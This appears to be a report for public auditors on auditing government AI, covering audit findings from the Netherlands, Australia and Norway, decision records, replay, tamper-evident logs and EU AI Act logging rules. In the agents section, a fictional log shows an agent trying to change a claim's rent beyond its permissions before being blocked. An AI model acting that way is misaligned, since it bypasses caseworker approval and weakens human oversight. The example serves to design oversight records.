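Many of the percentages are based on five to ten answers, so one country can shift a result by 10 to 20 percentage points. The larger limitation is that the offices in the joint audit measured readiness, such as whether a government had a strategy, a budget and guidelines, and did not test decisions. A government could do well on all nine topics while one of its agencies wrongly flagged thousands of tenants, and an agency could have an excellent model without any government strategy.

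### How to check a list

Checking each entry on a list can confirm that the listed systems exist, but it won't reveal missing ones. To find those, auditors have to start from records kept for another purpose and check whether the systems in them are on the list. GAO did something similar when it chose its 13 acquisitions. For the civilian agencies, its staff searched public inventories and news reports, then asked officials whether each system had a contract. Agency leaders also told them about a recent system that was not in the public inventory.

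Each kind of record has its own blind spots.

| Record | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Scoring, prediction or text generation in the specifications and later amendments | Features that a supplier adds in an update |
| Payments | Invoices from AI companies, card purchases and cloud charges for hosted models | Free tools, and AI included in the price of another product |
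| Software inventories | Installed products and the AI features switched on in each | Scripts and spreadsheets that staff wrote themselves |
| Data protection assessments | Profiling and automated processing of personal data | Systems that nobody assessed |
| Network records | Connections from the agency's computers to known AI services | Models on the agency's own servers, and work that a supplier does elsewhere |

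An auditor who lists AI systems using only data protection impact assessments can miss important ones. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit told parliament the police had carried out no such assessment for iTrechter, their profiling system.

Network records can show that a caseworker's computer connected to a chatbot forty times in a week, but often not whether the caseworker was drafting refusal letters or using it for something personal. The records also contain information about individual employees, so auditors should first settle their legal basis for using them and then ask the team what it used the service for.

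Auditors can use the overlap between two sources to estimate roughly how many AI systems are missing. Suppose a housing benefit agency lists 12 systems, and an auditor who searches payments and network records without looking at the list finds ten. If six of those ten are on the list, the list covers about 60% of the agency's systems. This suggests a total of about 20, since 12 is 60% of 20. The auditor has found four that the agency left out, and roughly another four are still unknown.

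Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that being in one source doesn't affect a system's chance of being in the other. In practice, a large and expensive system is more likely to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher than 20. The estimate is very uncertain with such small numbers, but an auditor who finds four of ten systems missing from the list already has good reason not to rely on it.

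When one decision matters most, following a few cases from start to finish may be quicker. The auditor sits with a caseworker, watches a claim move from the tenant's form to the payment, and asks at each step where the figures and text on the screen came from. This can uncover a supplier's new feature or a colleague's homemade script, whether or not anyone at the agency calls it AI. The method is too slow for an entire government, and it won't reveal a model that runs in the background unless the auditor also asks the technical staff how claims reach the caseworker. If the list is still incomplete after these checks, the auditor can report on the systems tested, say there may be others, and criticise the agency for not knowing what it uses.

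## What have audits of particular systems found, and what limits such audits?

Audits in the Netherlands, Australia and Norway have found many missing controls on government AI. Agencies had not checked models for bias, agreed with suppliers who was responsible for what, or kept track of who had access to the systems. The auditors learned much less about how often the systems were wrong, because they worked mainly from documents and interviews.

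### Three Dutch algorithms in 2021

For the report that introduced its framework, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked the ministries to list their most important algorithms that predict something or recommend an action. The ministries named 86, of which 29 made automated decisions. The court then tested the framework on three algorithms that were in daily use, had a substantial effect on people or businesses, and used different techniques. One was a decision tree, a series of if-then rules, that recommended extra checks on citizens' applications. Another detected unusual objects for inspectors, and the third recognised faces to control access to a building or site.

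The court wanted to improve its framework rather than judge the three systems, so it generalised its findings. All three algorithms came close to meeting the privacy requirements, and their owners reviewed them regularly. But the owners had spent far more effort on building the algorithms than on planning how to maintain them. Lawyers and policy advisers often had no part in developing them, although privacy experts and programmers did.

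IT general controls were the weakest area. Two of the three owners could not prove that theirs were adequate, partly because of outsourcing. Officials assumed that the supplier had proper controls, but when the court asked for proof, they had no proof or could not get it quickly.

One agency deliberately made its algorithm less transparent so that assessors would do their own checks. The algorithm flags a problem with an application but doesn't give the reason. This may reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. But it also prevents assessors from seeing when the algorithm has relied on something irrelevant or out of date.

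The court concluded in 2021 that algorithms need not be a black box for an independent auditor, since it had been able to examine all those it identified. This is weak evidence about the generative models that agencies have adopted since, because at most a tenth of the algorithms were complex and people were involved whenever one of them learned from data.

### Nine Dutch algorithms in 2022

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. It looked for systems in current use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk if something went wrong, and it wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not.

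| Organisation | What the algorithm does | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
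| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced, with no agreement on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | The same gap in responsibilities; no independent check of the results; no assessment of the consequences for data protection |
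| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses qualify for pandemic support | Weak IT general controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An unauthorised person could therefore have corrupted or deleted data without the organisation knowing whom to ask about it. The passport office had no means of its own to find out whether its algorithm rejected good photographs of some groups more often than others.

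The Dutch benefits department does roughly what the fictional housing benefit agency does. Its system automatically pays the allowance if an application meets all the conditions, and an official reviews the rest. The department failed the audit because of its IT general controls, not because the court had found tenants receiving the wrong amounts. The driver testing office passed because its controls were sound, but its pass does not show that the right people kept their licences.

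The result can't be generalized to the whole government either. The court chose algorithms partly because they were risky, so the share of all government algorithms with serious weaknesses may be well below two-thirds.

*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes how the court reaches a verdict. Auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control in the framework as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk, treating an ineffective control as a high risk unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. Next they decide whether the use of the algorithm meets the framework's requirements. If it doesn't, the court decides whether to record a formal shortcoming against the minister or raise a milder point of attention.

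Auditors using this method give an agency credit for safeguards outside the model. For example, the lack of a bias check would matter less in a system that matches number plates to addresses than in one that sends police officers to particular streets. But the auditors never have to run a case through the algorithm, so their verdict depends on the quality of what the agency hands over and what its staff say.

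### What the Dutch agencies did afterwards

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from two of them, the police and the migration service, "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It could only urge the responsible minister to make both organisations deal with the risks.

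Switching an algorithm off isn't necessarily safer. The Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. The court pointed out that staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The court has audited algorithms every year since 2022. According to van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, organisations gave privacy a higher priority after the audits and documented how they process data much better. One organisation was trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments with a small team. The auditors are reporting their own influence, and the improvement they describe is in documentation, which is also what they mainly examine.

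The audit for 2025 covered the police again, this time because of their profiling system, iTrechter. In June 2026 the court answered questions about it from a committee of the Tweede Kamer. The police could justify the characteristics in the profiles with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had done nothing to reduce the risk of indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral characteristic, such as a type of car, disadvantages one group. Every profile the court examined had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.

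The police could not always show that iTrechter was secure either, because some of its software is outdated. They plan to replace it. Four years after the court criticised the police for not checking the forecasting system from 2022 for bias, it found a similar gap in iTrechter. These are different systems, so this doesn't prove that the police ignored the earlier finding.

Annual audits, unlike one-off studies of an algorithm, let the Netherlands Court of Audit follow up on problems and keep pressing an agency to fix them. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the annual audit of the justice ministry, re-examined two ordinary IT systems that the prison service uses to manage care for offenders. The previous audit had found weak controls over access and changes. The controls had since improved, but the court kept the shortcoming open until the prison service fixes the remaining problems and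 shows that the improvements last.

### The Australian tax office's 43 models

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) covers a single agency in much more detail. In May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built, mostly to estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claims break the rules. A team of ten examined the tax office's general arrangements, the 14 models it had launched since July 2023, and four models for claims of work-related expenses, one of them still a pilot. The audit cost about A$893,000.

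The auditors first had trouble establishing which AI systems the tax office used. In September 2024 the office told them that it had listed all its uses of AI. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, starting in 2016. It had retired the original models, but in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software with AI for similar work.

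According to the tax office, none of the 43 models made fully automated decisions. But 13 of them triggered automated actions, such as messages to taxpayers, and seven of those 13 models automatically selected cases for compliance action. An official would still decide each selected case, but the model had determined which taxpayers the official looked at.

The audit's best-known figure is that 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment by August 2024. This somewhat overstates how often the tax office broke its own rule, which has required an assessment for new and significantly changed activities since January 2022. Of the 43 models, 21 were older than the rule. Of the 22 newer ones, 12 had no assessment. The office accepted that two of the older models had changed significantly, and neither of those had an assessment. By the office's count, 14 of the 24 models that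 needed an assessment (58%) lacked one. The auditors questioned this count because the office's guidance treats an update to a model's data as a significant change.

For the 14 recent models, the auditors found:

- no evidence that anyone had assessed bias and fairness during development
- no technical performance benchmarks that a model had to meet before launch
- technical performance measures after launch for only one model
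- no monitoring of effects on results, such as staff hours saved or revenue collected
- two models for which the tax office had not separated the duties of building software and putting it into use

All 14 had been running for less than a year when the auditors assessed them, so it was early for a full evaluation. The missing benchmarks are still a failing, because the office needed them before launch.

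The paperwork that existed was not always reliable. Staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for the 14 models were "reviewed and accepted", but the auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The tax office explained that it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record later changes elsewhere. An auditor who relied on the checklists alone would have concluded that the control worked.

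An auditor may learn little from a good performance figure alone, as the models for work-related expenses show. The tax office reported that officials had adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of the closed cases from one model and 99.60% of those from another. In this report's terms, these are precision figures. But the office's regular reporting left out the baseline from before it introduced the models. If officials had already adjusted nearly all the cases they chose by other methods, the models would have added little. Earlier testing suggests they did add something, because one model was 19 percentage points better than its predecessor at selecting incorrect claims. None of these figures measures how many incorrect claims the models missed.

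The auditors relied on the tax office for these figures. They walked through its systems and analysed selected models, but they aimed to assess whether the office had effective arrangements, not how often its models were wrong. They found the arrangements "partly effective" and made seven recommendations, including that the office complete the ethics assessments, define who is accountable for each model, and write procedures for designing and launching models.

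The Australian Taxation Office announced on the day the audit came out that it agreed to all seven recommendations, in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). It had already made some changes during the audit, including completing a data ethics assessment for the expenses models in December 2024, more than three years after launching the first of them. It moved the deadline for its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025, and planned to have office-wide monitoring of its models by December 2026.

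### Norway's survey and four cases

The National Audit Office of Norway (Riksrevisjonen) developed its rating method for *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The auditors surveyed about 200 agencies, 66 of which gave detailed answers on nearly 200 AI systems. They then studied four projects more closely, at the tax administration, the labour inspectorate, the public pension fund and St. Olav's Hospital. They chose these partly for the complexity of the models and the use of personal data. All four systems support decisions that people make.

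Fewer than half of the agencies had any experience with AI, even though the auditors' broad definition included simple software bots. Among those that had developed systems, more than 60% had followed written guidelines on data processing and building in privacy. Fewer than half had guidelines on testing for bias in systems that use personal data.

The developers of the four projects had done most to ensure security and privacy and had run few tests for bias. None had analysed whether the system worked equally well for different groups of people. The documentation also did not make clear why the developers had chosen one model over another.

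The auditors were right not to accept the project teams' assumption that their systems treated people equally because everyone was subject to the same calculations and a person always made the decision. A model can apply the same calculation to every patient and still miss illnesses more often in a group that was rare in its training data. A doctor who relies on the result may then miss them too.

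Norway's auditors chose the mildest of their three levels of criticism, "unsatisfactory". They directed it at the digitalisation ministry for doing too little to help agencies use AI well and responsibly, and for having no overview of where the government was using it. The criticism is therefore not a judgment of the accuracy of any of the four systems. The auditors used surveys, interviews, documents and case studies, and their findings concern which tests the agencies had run. It is useful to know that nobody has compared results between groups, but this doesn't show whether the results differ.

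### Too few specialists

None of the three offices has presented its approach to auditing AI as final. In her foreword to the tax office audit, Australia's auditor-general, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office would concentrate on governance while it develops the ability to test AI tools more deeply, which will take investment in knowledge, methods and skills. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, an audit of the agency that pays Australian benefits, also has criteria about management, covering oversight, implementation, and whether the agency's decisions are transparent and subject to suitable quality assurance.

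Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that no single specialism gave the Dutch auditors the whole picture, so their teams combine several. The Netherlands Court of Audit had learned this from the first three algorithms it audited. According to INTOSAI Journal, it found that different people use a collection of algorithms at different stages of a process, and that lawyers and data scientists meant different things by "bias".

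Recruitment is difficult too. Less than 1% of AI graduates in the United States chose a government job over one in academia or business, according to a figure cited by Genaro-Moya and colleagues. Audit offices have to compete for these graduates with the agencies they audit.

The National Audit Office in London gives an idea of how long it may take to build this capacity. Its 2026 AI strategy divides the work into stages:

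| Period | What the office expects of its audits of government AI |
|---|---|
| From 2025 | Developing basic methods and skills, and finding out where government uses AI |
| 2026-27 | A small number of case studies |
| 2027-29 | Consistent methods in its priority audits |
| 2030-35 | Audits of AI as a routine part of its work |
| 2035 onwards | Methods that adapt as AI and its risks change |

The office is setting up a working group on methods in 2026-27 and plans to include AI systems and controls in relevant audits the following year. Its planned actions for 2028-29 and beyond include routinely covering AI-enabled services in its audits, which is slightly more ambitious than the stages above. But the Department for Work and Pensions already uses machine learning against benefit fraud, and a model that a department launches today could be several versions old before such audits are routine.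 The office could still examine an urgent case sooner, but under this timetable parliament will hear about only a few selected systems for several years.

### Suppliers and the limits of an auditor's powers

Even skilled auditors need access to the system, and suppliers may keep a model secret. Suppliers managed two of the first three algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit tested. In the 2022 audit, the passport office could not verify its algorithm's results itself, so it had no test results of its own to show the court.

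An auditor in this position can still report that the agency doesn't know whether its system works, which is a serious finding. An auditor can sometimes also test a system without access to the supplier's code. At the passport office, for example, auditors could in principle submit a varied set of photographs that experts had already judged and count how many the system wrongly rejects. They would need the office's cooperation, suitable photographs and permission to use them.

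An audit office's mandate also limits what it can do. The Dutch Court of Audit can't order the police to check a system for bias, and it avoids questions that it considers political. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked whether the government should have one digital workplace for its officials or two, the court said it made no recommendation because the choice was political. By the same reasoning, an audit office can criticise the police for failing to check their forecasts, but parliament decides whether the police should forecast crime at all.

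Audits are also limited by their scope. The court examined how the police manage the risks of iTrechter, but not whether the sensors associated with it, such as number plate cameras, comply with privacy law. Such limits are reasonable because no audit can cover everything, but a reader who knows the court audited iTrechter could easily assume that it checked the cameras too.

### Agencies without standards of their own

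In 2021 the Dutch government had no common requirements for algorithms. Almost all the officials who completed the court's questionnaire wanted a single set of guidelines, but officials at three ministries said generic standards would not work. The court found that the risks of the three algorithms it examined were fairly generic, and it wrote the requirements itself. An office that writes the criteria and audits against them can seem to be both legislator and judge. The court reduced this problem by building on existing laws and standards, consulting the agencies, and publishing the framework more than a year before its verdicts on the nine algorithms.

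The Australian auditors drew on several sources, including an international standard for managing AI, the country's 2019 AI ethics principles and a national framework from June 2024. The tax office had launched all 14 models before that framework appeared, so it could reasonably object to any criticism based on the framework alone. It could not make the same objection about the missing ethics assessments, because it had made them mandatory itself in January 2022. Findings based on an agency's own rules are the hardest to dispute, which makes it difficult for auditors to criticise agencies that have few rules.

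The tax office also had not set a performance level below which it would retrain or retire a model, so the auditors could not say that any model had fallen short. Auditors cannot always use an agreed standard instead, because Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that there is no standardised way to deal with bias or to choose a model. An auditor can therefore more easily show that an agency ignored such a question than that it answered it wrongly.

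### Should auditors start with governance?

Auditors have good reasons to examine governance first. Testing a model's outputs is of little use if anyone can later change the model unnoticed. A weakness in governance also usually affects many systems. The Australian tax office's missing procedures affected every model it built, and one recommendation could improve all the later ones. The Dutch auditors noticed that governance problems tended to accompany problems in other areas. An agency that did not monitor an algorithm's performance often could not show that it had dealt with the model's other risks.

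Auditors also already know how to examine controls, and they find many problems with them. The Australian National Audit Office reported in its *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* that 71% of the findings in its 2025-26 interim audits concerned IT controls, up from 65% a year earlier. This share partly reflects where auditors look, and it covers all IT, not only AI. But it suggests that agencies are adding AI to systems that often have basic weaknesses.

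The objection is that an agency with sound paperwork can still make wrong decisions. The housing benefit agency could have a named owner for its model, a complete ethics assessment, well-managed access rights and a monitoring plan, and still underpay every tenant with a weekly rent because of one conversion error. If nobody monitored weekly rents separately, auditors of its governance would probably rate it well. Conversely, an agency with poor records may have an accurate model, which is perhaps true of the Australian expenses models.

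Agencies also respond to what auditors examine. If an audit office asks only for documents, agencies will produce more documents, and staff may start signing checklists for reviews that nobody carried out.

According to DutchNews.nl (2026), inspectors from outside the audit office found that the Dutch probation service's system for predicting reoffending was wrong 20% of the time. The service uses the system in about 44,000 cases a year, which implies roughly 8,800 wrong results. Judges use the resulting reports when they decide on sentences and early release. The error rate does not show how many of those decisions would have been different without the errors, but it gives parliament a much better idea of the scale of the problem than a finding that an assessment is missing.

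Starting with governance is therefore sensible only if auditors go on to test outputs. They can run a small test long before they have a team of data scientists, especially where fixed rules determine the result. An auditor who knows the housing benefit rules could draw 60 awards at random and recalculate them by hand. If 5% of all awards were wrong, there would be about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the sample. A predictive model is harder to test because there is no legally correct risk score to compare it with, but auditors can still have experienced caseworkers re-examine some of the claims the model did not flag, without showing them the scores.

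## What records make an AI-assisted decision auditable?

An auditor can judge an AI-assisted decision only if the agency's records show why the case got that result on that date. For a housing benefit claim, the records need to show what information the model received, which version of the model scored the claim, what the caseworker saw and did, and what the agency told the tenant. Records that let an outsider reconstruct all this are called an audit trail.

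### The record of one decision

Suppose the housing benefit agency's model flags a claim in March 2026, and the caseworker finds that the tenant earns €180 a month more than they declared. In this fictional scheme, each extra euro of income reduces the award by 30 cents. The caseworker therefore cuts the award by €54, from €246 to €192 a month. A complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the auditor needs it for |
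|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | HB-2026-041873 | Linking the decision to payments, letters and any appeal |
| Time | Scored 12 March 2026, 10:42; decided 16 March, 14:05 | Finding the rules in force at that moment |
| Inputs as the model saw them | Declared income €1,640 a month; income in the tax register €1,820; rent €780 a month; household of two | Finding errors that arose between the form and the model |
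| Data source versions | Claim form of 9 March; register extract of 1 March | Checking whether the data were out of date |
| Model version | Risk model 3.2; data preparation code 3.2.1 | Running the case again |
| Threshold | 0.22, in use since 5 January | Checking that the agency treated all claims that day alike |
| Output | Score 0.31; flagged | Comparing with the result of a new run |
| What the official saw | "Check income", both income figures and a proposed award of €246, but no score | Judging what the caseworker could have noticed |
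| Official's action and reasons | Caseworker 117 asked for payslips, found a second job and cut the award to €192 | Recalculating the award and checking the caseworker's authority |
| Notice sent | Letter of 17 March with the amount, the reason, the use of a model and the right to appeal | Checking that the tenant could challenge the decision |

The record should include the model's inputs, which are easy to overlook when the agency already keeps the claim form. If a tenant writes that the rent is €180 a week and the software passes this to the model as €180 a month, the error appears only in the inputs. Software can also fill in values that nobody supplied, and the record should mark these as assumptions. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes an example in OXREC, the probation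 service's tool for predicting reoffending. The service had left out the question about severe psychiatric illness, so the software treated everyone as having no such illness.

A caseworker's name alone is weak evidence that a person controlled the decision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends also documenting the reviewer's authority, what should trigger an intervention and where the reviewer can escalate a problem.

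The 98,000 claims that the model does not flag need the same record, except for the caseworker's part. If the agency deletes their scores, an auditor can check how caseworkers handled the flagged claims but not how many wrong claims fell just below the threshold.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a recorded case through the same model version again to see whether the recorded output returns. For the claim above, an auditor would:

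1. Check that nobody has altered the record.
2. Install model 3.2 and its data preparation code on a separate computer, so that the test can't affect live claims.
3. Rebuild the inputs from the claim form and the register extract, and compare them with the recorded inputs.
4. Run the recorded inputs through the model and compare the new score with 0.31.
5. Apply the threshold of 0.22 and check that the model still flags the claim.

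A difference in the sixth decimal place usually comes from rounding on different hardware. A new score of 0.19 would be serious, because the model would not have flagged the claim at that score. Someone may have altered the record or changed the model without approval, or the log may name the wrong version.

Replaying more claims helps the auditor find the cause of a mismatch. If no claim after 2 February matches, someone probably changed the system that day. If version 3.1 returns exactly 0.31, the version number in the log is probably wrong. If only claims with a missing payslip differ, the data preparation code may have started to fill that gap differently. One mismatch among hundreds of matches suggests a problem with that record. Until the agency can explain a mismatch, the auditor shouldn't rely on the affected logs.

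If replaying a decision gives the recorded result, that shows the system worked as recorded, but not that it worked correctly. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service's software had swapped OXREC's formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. The software also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The inspectors used the version control system, the code and the design documents to establish that both errors dated from 2018. A replay of any assessment since then would presumably have matched, because the software would have made the same mistakes again. The inspectors found the errors by comparing the software with how OXREC was supposed to work.

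They then simulated every possible combination of inputs, with and without the errors in the software and the method. For general reoffending, the risk category was too low in 14% of the simulated results and too high in 7%, so about 21% were wrong. These percentages are shares of possible combinations rather than of real people, and some combinations are much more common than others. The earlier estimate of 8,800 wrong results a year, based on the error rate in DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), is therefore unreliable. If the probation service has kept the inputs from its real cases, it could recalculate the results and count the errors.

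### Generative models

A generative model's output depends on more than the tenant's data, so the record must also include the agency's standing instructions to the model, the caseworker's request, any documents the software retrieved, the settings, the exact model version and the full output. If a summary of the tenant's file omits a rent increase, the auditor can use these records to tell whether the software failed to retrieve the new lease or the model received the lease and left the increase out.

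When an agency uses AI to summarize material for a decision, it should keep the source as well as the summary. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the purchase of AI tools that write medical notes. Evaluators had noticed inaccuracies, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved suppliers' tools. An auditor who has only the note can't tell which parts the tool invented.

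Replay is also less conclusive. Suppliers update the models they host and eventually retire old versions, which the agency can then no longer run. Even the same version can give different answers, because it usually generates each word partly at random. An agency can turn this randomness off, but small differences often remain because the supplier's servers process requests in groups and round numbers slightly differently each time.

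A different answer therefore doesn't prove that someone altered the log. An auditor can instead run the same request 50 times. If six of the summaries omit the rent increase, the model makes this mistake in roughly 12% of runs on that file. But only the stored output can show what the caseworker read.

Officials may also use chatbots that their agency doesn't control. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that the government's monitoring software tracked which AI websites staff visited and how long their queries were. From April to August 2025, the only approved chatbot accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites. For the other 94%, the government probably had no record of the questions or answers.

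### Agents

An agent's record has to include every tool call, meaning each time it uses other software to read, change or send something. It also has to show what permission the agent had. Part of a log for another claim might look like this:

| Time | Tool call | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Open the claim file | May read claims in its queue | No payslip on file |
| 09:14:09 | Send the tenant a standard letter | May send standard letters without approval | Letter sent |
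| 09:14:15 | Look up the rent in the tenancy register | May read the register | €650 a month |
| 09:14:31 | Change the rent on the claim from €600 to €650 | None; a caseworker must approve changes | Blocked |

The log should include the blocked attempt because it shows both that the control worked and that the agent tried to exceed its permissions. The software that carries out the agent's calls should write the log, since the agent's own summary may be incomplete or wrong. The agent also needs its own user account, because if it uses a caseworker's account, the auditor can't tell which of them changed a claim.

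To rerun an agent, an auditor has to feed it the recorded result of each call instead of connecting it to the live systems. On the live systems, the agent might send the tenant a second letter, and it would find today's rent instead of the rent at the time. If the agent makes a different call from the one in the log, there is no recorded result to return, so the replay has to stop.

### Records about the system

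The model version in a decision record is useful only if auditors can use it to find other records about that version. The agency should keep the training data or a way to recreate it, the test results, the approval of each change and a list of incidents. Beckstrom also recommends extensive records of the hardware and software the developers used, so that someone else can reproduce the model.

Test results can reveal a problem that existed before launch. OXREC's developers built it with data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid compared how well it ranked people by risk in Sweden and in a Dutch validation study. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, OXREC scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch study.

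The records should also define each input. For 11 of OXREC's 13 variables, the Dutch definition differed from the original. In Sweden a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for children. An auditor who saw only "employed: yes" in an old record could easily misunderstand it.

Auditors can check an approval by comparing the date it was signed with the change's go-live date recorded in version control. As the Australian tax office's checklists showed, a signature alone doesn't prove that anyone reviewed anything. An incident record should give the model versions and dates affected. If version 3.2 misread one type of payslip for six weeks, the agency could use those details to search its decision records for the claims it needs to correct.

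### Detecting altered logs

An auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten the log. Many agencies in the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 audit did not know who had access.

A hash chain can reveal changes. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the record produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's code from that record and the code before it:

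code of record 500 = hash(record 500 + code of record 499)

If someone changes the score in record 500 from 0.31 to 0.13, its code no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later record. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate all the codes. The agency can make this detectable by sending the latest code to the audit office every evening, because a rewritten log will not produce the code that the auditor already holds.

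Write-once storage prevents records from being overwritten or deleted before a set date, so an auditor can compare the protected copy with the agency's working database and find any changes.

Neither method can show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that every decision has a record. To test completeness, auditors can match the log to the payments. If the agency paid 100,000 claims but has only 99,400 decision records, it must explain the 600 missing records.

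### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act would probably treat the housing benefit model as high-risk, because the Act lists assessing people's eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. Three of the Act's articles deal with logs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Their logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. The act sets no such fields for a benefits model, so a log that omits the threshold could still comply.

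Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, to monitor how it works, and to tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

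None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates are now:

| Type of system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as assessing benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
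| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Intended for public authorities and already in use on the relevant date above | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

If the agency doesn't significantly change its 2026 model, it may therefore have no duty under the act to keep logs until August 2030.

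Some software falls outside the act. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that OXREC was an AI system, although the probation service disagreed because OXREC does not keep learning. But the inspectorate did not consider three of the service's other risk tools to be AI systems, because people had devised their scoring rules. By the same reasoning, the act's logging duties would not apply to the agency's entitlement software, even though it calculates every award.

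The act also gives audit offices no general right to the logs. Under the amended text, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the national authorities that enforce the act. An audit office that is not one of these bodies has to use its own legal powers.

### Public records law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and essential transactions, including the information needed to protect the rights of people affected by those decisions. The Act covers records in any form, and agencies may destroy them only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States. A log that explains why someone lost a benefit seems to qualify. But the Act doesn't mention thresholds or model versions, so an agency could decide that a short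 note is adequate.

The UK's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to arrange for the safekeeping of their records and to select those worth preserving permanently. It mainly governs existing records and contains no general duty to create one for each decision. It doesn't cover local councils, which administer Housing Benefit. Councils in England and Wales have a separate, rather vague duty to make proper arrangements for their documents. In both countries, an auditor may find it easier to criticise an agency for destroying a log than for never creating one.

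### Is six months long enough?

Six months is too short for most audits. Suppose the housing benefit agency's financial year is the calendar year, it keeps logs for exactly six months, and auditors start testing the 2026 decisions on 1 April 2027. By then the agency has deleted the logs from January to September, including the one for the claim above. A random sample of the remaining 2026 logs would cover only October to December. By 1 July 2027 no logs from 2026 are left.

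Many audits start much later than that. The Dutch inspectors examined OXREC in 2025, seven years after the errors began. GAO reported on the Small Business Administration's fraud model five years after the agency adopted it.

Six months is only the minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. For a benefits model, an auditor could reasonably argue that this means keeping the logs for as long as the tenant can appeal, the agency can reclaim money or the audit of that year is still open. National law can set a longer period, but data protection law may require a shorter one. Article 18 of the act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor may find a detailed description of a model but no record of how it scored anyone.

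### Privacy and cost

The longer an agency keeps detailed logs, the more personal information it can lose or misuse. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

In New South Wales, Australia, cameras and software look for drivers without seatbelts. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, no human sees most of the images, and the system promptly deletes those in which it finds no offence. This protects drivers who did nothing wrong, but an auditor can't use the deleted images to estimate how many offences the software missed. The transport agency could keep a small random sample of the images that would otherwise be deleted for a few weeks, have staff check them, and then keep only the results.

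The housing benefit agency has more options because it needs the claim data anyway. It can use claim numbers instead of names in the log, store the key separately and restrict who can see it. It can also delete a record from a hash chain and leave only the record's code in place. It should add a random value to each record before calculating the code and delete that value with the record, so that nobody can recover the data by testing guesses against the code.

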